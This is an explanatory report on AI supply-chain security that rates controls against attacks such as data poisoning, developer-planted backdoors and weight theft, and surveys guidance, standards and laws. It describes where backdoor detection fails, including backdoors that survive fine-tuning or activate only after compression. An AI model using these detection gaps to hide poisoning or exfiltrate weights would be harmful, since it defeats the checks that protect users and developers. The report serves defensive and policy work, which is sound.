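The matrix below rates each control as it works when people apply it fully and check the results. "Prevents" means the control can stop the attack, "detects" means it can reveal the attack, and "limits" means it helps people find and replace affected components. A dash means no useful effect. The matrix includes safe file formats, data filters and tests of the model's behaviour for comparison.

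| Attack | Signing | Provenance records and AIBOMs | Chip attestation and protected hardware | Replay of training | Data filters | Safe file formats | Behaviour tests and backdoor detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit chips | – | – | Detects | – | – | – | – |
| Hardware trojans | – | – | – | Detects | – | – | Detects |
| Theft of stored weights | – | – | Prevents | – | – | – | – |
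| Copying a model by querying it | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Eavesdropping on encrypted traffic | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Bit flips in a GPU's memory | – | – | – | Detects | – | – | Detects |
| Poisoned public data | – | Limits | – | – | Prevents | – | Detects |
| Tampering in the training cluster | – | Limits | Prevents | Detects | – | – | Detects |
| Backdoor planted by the developer | – | Limits | Detects | Detects | – | – | Detects |
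| Model file altered after release | Prevents | Limits | – | – | – | – | Detects |
| Malicious code in a model file | Prevents | Limits | – | – | – | Prevents | – |
| Compromised package or update | Prevents | Detects | – | – | – | – | – |

Technical controls protect best against changes to a finished file, which signing prevents as long as users accept only signers they trust and the attacker doesn't control the release system. A provenance record that listed where the build fetched its code might have exposed LiteLLM's October release, because the attacker had substituted an account with a slightly different name.

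The rows for copying a model through queries and eavesdropping on traffic are empty because both attacks work even when the model is sound. Providers instead have to watch accounts for suspicious patterns and disguise the size and timing of messages.

These controls offer weak protection against poisoned public data, despite its three entries. Signatures, records and replays can't reveal poison in data that the developer openly used. The remaining controls are filters, which can miss well-written poison, and detectors, which have worked on small sets of known backdoors. A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness by hiding poison in the published dataset.

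Hardware trojans and bit flips that act only while the model is serving users are hard to catch, because neither replaying the training nor checking a signature when the model loads can reveal them. The remaining option is to test the model regularly on questions with known answers, which catches only cruder damage.

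## What do standards and laws now require?

The law requires few organisations to use the controls that could protect an AI supply chain. Government agencies publish voluntary advice. Standards contain more precise requirements, which a company can choose to meet and a customer can write into a contract. Some laws apply, but the European Union has postponed its main rule on poisoned data and models until at least December 2027, and California lets developers decide how well to protect their model weights.

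### Advice from government agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber-security and electronic intelligence agency, published the first version of the eight-nation guidance in October 2025. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US then helped expand it into the March 2026 version. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes, which include new advice on quarantining data and testing how models perform.

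The guidance is for organisations that develop AI and for those that only buy it. For each risk, it suggests a question to ask suppliers, such as how they make sure nobody has tampered with the training data. The agencies recommend keeping outside data on isolated machines until automated tests have checked it for poisoning, and removing sensitive details that a model might memorise. For models, they recommend file formats that can't run code, a register of approved versions, and performance tests before and during use. They also want buyers to demand an AI bill of materials.

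Their hardware advice is ordinary and covers signed drivers and firmware, a start-up process that verifies them, and a separate network for administrators. They also suggest that supplier contracts include a right to audit and limits on training with the customer's data.

Some of the advice on poisoned models is optimistic. The agencies suggest training several models on different datasets and investigating any that give unusual answers. Comparing models this way could expose crude poisoning, but a backdoored model may give unusual answers only when the trigger is present. The agencies also say pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model can reduce some poisoning attacks. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor survived three rounds of clean training, and Egashira and colleagues built models that misbehaved only after compression.

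The guidance labels attacks with codes from a taxonomy published by NIST, the US standards institute, so that buyers and suppliers mean the same thing by terms such as "model poisoning". NIST (2026) released a new draft, with a focus on AI agents, on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It refers to "SI systems" because the US government now calls AI "Super Intelligence". The taxonomy defines terms and describes defences but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. Batzolis and colleagues criticised the 2025 edition for treating everything before deployment as one training phase, which hides the difference between a bribed annotator and a tampered download.

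NIST's Cyber AI Profile could have more practical influence. Organisations use NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to plan their security, and the profile adapts it to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 that covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns the AI supply chain directly. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST said a workshop that month would inform the next draft, so the profile was not yet final.

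The profile is not binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, an article for companies' legal advisers, warns that regulators and plaintiffs may treat the profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. After a breach, a victim's lawyer could ask why the company skipped a precaution that NIST recommended.

### The UK code and the European standard

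The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government always intended it as the basis for an international standard. It took the code to ETSI, one of the European Union's three official standards bodies, which published a first version in April 2025. ETSI published the full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but it remains voluntary for companies.

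The standard has 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. In each, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Its requirements depend on an organisation's role. Suppose a university trains a model on X-rays, a small firm adapts it, and a hospital uses the result:

- The university is a developer. It must document where any public training data came from and how it uses that data, publish hashes of the model's components, and test the model's security before release.
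- The small firm is also a developer, because adapting a model counts as development. It must assess the risks of the university's model and run the evaluations again itself, even if the university has published good results.
- The hospital is a system operator. It must test the system before using it, keep logs, and tell its staff before it updates the model. If it chooses a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice in writing and add other safeguards.

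A separate role, data custodian, covers whoever controls access to the data and its integrity, which could be the hospitals that supplied the X-rays.

The most distinctive requirement is ETSI's rule that developers keep records of their public training data. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, "if at all", and the records would help them investigate. The records should include at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection. If somebody later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether its model trained on the poisoned version.

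These records wouldn't repair the model. The standard requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for problems they can't fix. It doesn't specifically require them to retrain or withdraw a poisoned model, and it only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good version.

The standard requires developers to publish hashes but doesn't explicitly require digital signatures, which offer stronger protection. Developers must also protect confidential weights and limit attacks through their customer interface, for example by restricting how fast customers can send requests. The standard contains little about chips, a gap that ETSI (2026) partly filled in June with TS 104 033, a specification for the computing platforms that train and run models. The specification covers how to protect models and data in storage, in transit and in use.

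The UK government says the UK code is unlikely to cover companies that sell or offer models without developing or deploying them, and that these companies should follow its code for software instead. A site that only hosts other people's models would probably be in this group, although attackers have often used such sites to distribute malicious files.

ETSI is working on ways to check compliance. EN 304 223 refers to a separate document, TS 104 216, for assessing systems against its requirements. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK, reported in January 2026 that this document was still being developed. That month ETSI (2026) also published a method for automated, continuous checks, on the grounds that an occasional audit isn't enough for a system that keeps changing. For example, an X-ray model's weights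 may change within two months of passing an audit.

### Defending against the most capable attackers

EN 304 223 sets a minimum for ordinary organisations, which would not stop a determined state from stealing a leading AI company's weights. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND defined its five security levels by the strongest attack that each should be able to stop:

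| Level | Attackers | Approximate effort behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

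Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who uploaded confidential files, was an insider, which puts him at level 3. The levels describe attackers, and a company can't tell which level it has reached just by counting its security measures.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what level 5 might require. Their non-profit, the SL5 Task Force, worked with government specialists and security staff from AI companies. It wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The first draft, published in March 2026, concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. The standard is voluntary, and a company's own security chief or site security manager would certify its facilities.

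The draft requires companies to keep their most capable models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in even more isolated areas, where only tested and signed programs may run. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers must be made on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model at several sites.

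Under the draft, buyers would have to inspect hardware for counterfeits and tampering, test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, and impose the same security terms on their suppliers' suppliers. Each link between sites would need two encryption devices from different suppliers, and the chips would have to be able to keep weights secret from the rest of the machine. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of this protection, and that vendors don't promise that their commercial products will resist physical attacks. The TEE.fail researchers exploited both limitations in an earlier generation of equipment.

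The draft treats training data as a supply-chain component that can carry an attack, much as a chip can. All outside data must first go to a separate holding area, where automated tools check it for poisoning and other hostile content. Data that passes can move to internal systems, while people review what the tools flag. But Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and say the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so they also require companies to fund detection research.

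Human review doesn't solve the problem at this scale. Open-1B, Gensyn's replayable model, trained on 332 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 5% of them would leave about 16.6 million to review. At one document a minute, 100 people working eight hours a day would need almost 350 working days. The draft allows companies to review only a sample, but then some decisions depend on the filter alone. Reviewers also don't see poisoned documents that the filter fails to flag.

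*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, calls for government help through a national programme to reach that level. Thiergart and colleagues also suspect that private background checks may not be enough to keep out foreign agents, and that companies may need government help with vetting.

### Requirements set by buyers

A customer can make a voluntary standard binding by including it in a contract. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme that helps organisations use AI standards, expects buyers to cite EN 304 223 in their purchasing rules and requirements for suppliers. A hospital could refuse to buy an X-ray system unless its maker met the standard. But a small hospital has little power over a large AI company, and its staff might not be able to check whether the company meets the standard.

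The US Department of Defense has more bargaining power. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, enacted in December 2025, requires the department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys. These must address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and insider threats, and they cover a model's weights as well as its software. The department must build on its existing security rules for contractors and concentrate on the systems that would most interest foreign states. The law itself does not specify how a supplier should detect poisoned data. Contractors have to meet the requirements only once the department adds them to its purchasing rules or contracts.

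Since 2014, many large defence contractors have had to maintain systems for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronic parts, whether or not the parts are for AI. The 2026 act also bans AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from the department's systems, even without evidence that a model contains a backdoor.

### Laws

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming attacks on training data and models. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as many used in hiring or policing, to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality, flaws in the model, and model poisoning, which the Act defines as tampering with ready-made components used in training.

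These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. But since August 2025, a separate article has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cyber-security for those models and their physical infrastructure.

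Article 15 doesn't specify what counts as an adequate measure against poisoning. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on that at the European Commission's request. Their draft standard, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It contains separate measures for preventing, detecting and dealing with each type of attack, as well as tests of how well a system resists poisoning. If the EU cites the finished standard in its official journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

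If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft lets providers use another and justify it in their technical documents. CEN-CENELEC states that no set of measures can eliminate every risk, so a compliant system may still contain a backdoor. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses its own compliance. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

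California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or unauthorised changes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

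SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer that published a weak promise and kept it would comply with this part of the law, although customers and journalists could read the promise. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model and kept it secret, the developer might therefore never have to report the theft.

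The main documents compare as follows:

| Document | Force | Date | Whom it covers | How anyone checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-nation guidance | Advice | Updated March 2026 | Organisations that develop or use AI | No formal check |
| NIST taxonomy and Cyber AI Profile | Advice, both published as drafts | November 2026 and December 2025 | Organisations that choose to use them | No formal check |
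| UK government code | Voluntary code | January 2025 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Organisations check themselves |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard, binding if a contract requires it | December 2025 | Developers, operators and data custodians | A separate assessment document, or the buyer's own audit |
| SL5 standard | Voluntary, preliminary draft | March 2026 | Companies with the most capable models | The company's own security officer certifies its sites |
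| US defence act, section 1513 | Purchasing condition | December 2025 | Suppliers of AI to the department, once it adopts the rules | Through defence contracts |
| California's SB 53 | Law | January 2026 | The largest AI developers | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Mostly self-assessment, with fines |

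### Which requirements are new?

Much of what these documents contain would look familiar to a security officer who had never worked with AI. The newer requirements mostly concern data and models:

| Component | Ordinary security | New or substantially changed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Limit access, check hashes, keep backups | Record the source and collection time of web pages, quarantine outside data, test for poisoning |
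| Models | Control versions, publish hashes, restrict access | Repeat the developer's evaluations, watch for changes in behaviour, limit copying through queries |
| Software | Verify and update packages, list dependencies, limit permissions | Keep a log of changes to a model's standing instructions |
| Hardware | Check for counterfeits, sign firmware, use several suppliers | Use AI chips that protect weights from the rest of the machine, limit outgoing data physically |
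| Suppliers | Assess their security, require incident reports, reserve a right to audit | Restrict training on customers' data, obtain details of a model's training |

The division is not always sharp. Hospitals and banks tracked where their data came from long before language models existed, and limits on requests also protect ordinary websites. But buyers of traditional software seldom have to consider whether a comment that a stranger posted online three years ago could affect the product.

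CEN-CENELEC leaves conventional security out of prEN 18282 and assumes that organisations will follow other standards for it. The draft is therefore focused, but it is not a complete security plan for a provider. For example, measures against poisoning would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack.

The existing rules also tend to produce evidence late in a system's life. Batzolis and colleagues sorted the provisions of the AI Act, NIST's general framework for AI risk and an international management standard by the stage they concern. They found that records and reports are concentrated in distribution and use, while developers make the most consequential choices earlier, when they select data and train the model. The researchers sorted the provisions using their own judgement and didn't examine whether companies comply. A regulator who first sees a model at deployment can't easily reconstruct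 what went into it. ETSI's requirement to document public training data partly addresses this, but only if the developer keeps accurate records and lets others see them.

### Objections and evidence of compliance

The clearest record of objections comes from the consultation on the UK code. According to the UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), 80% of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question supported a voluntary code followed by an international standard, and 11%, or about 13, opposed it. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. Only 32 respondents explained their answers, so the consultation is a better guide to the arguments than to how many people hold them.

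Some respondents were confused by the number of British cyber-security codes, and others preferred that the UK government join American and European efforts. The government replied that its codes fit together and that it was already working with those partners. It chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast. But a company that develops an AI hiring tool in Britain and sells it in Europe may still have to read the UK's codes, EN 304 223, the AI Act and prEN 18282, some of which repeat one another in different words.

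Respondents also doubted that organisations could find enough people with the right skills. In response, the government commissioned a guide to following the code, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized companies. A small firm can learn from a guide which records to keep, but it still needs an expert who knows how to look for a backdoor. EN 304 223 recommends independent testers with AI skills but doesn't require them, which spares small developers the expense and makes their test results less convincing.

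Some requirements are much more expensive to meet than others. A program that collects web pages already has each page's address and the time, so recording them costs little. Repeating a model's evaluations costs more, and only the largest companies can afford a shielded building with specially designed chips. The documents partly allow for these differences. ETSI lets operators consider cost when choosing controls and notes that some provisions are less applicable to open-source models, while SB 53's main duties don't apply to small developers. These exemptions leave gaps, because a small group can release a backdoored model that millions of people download.

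There is little public evidence of how well organisations follow these documents. Article 15's duties don't apply yet, so regulators can't enforce them. Some large publishers have adopted signing, but most of the AI bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues compiled listed no training datasets. These omissions don't prove the developers broke EN 304 223, since most never promised to follow it and it lets them keep their records private. But a buyer who asked for a complete bill of materials today, as the eight agencies recommend, would often have to make an exception or choose another model.
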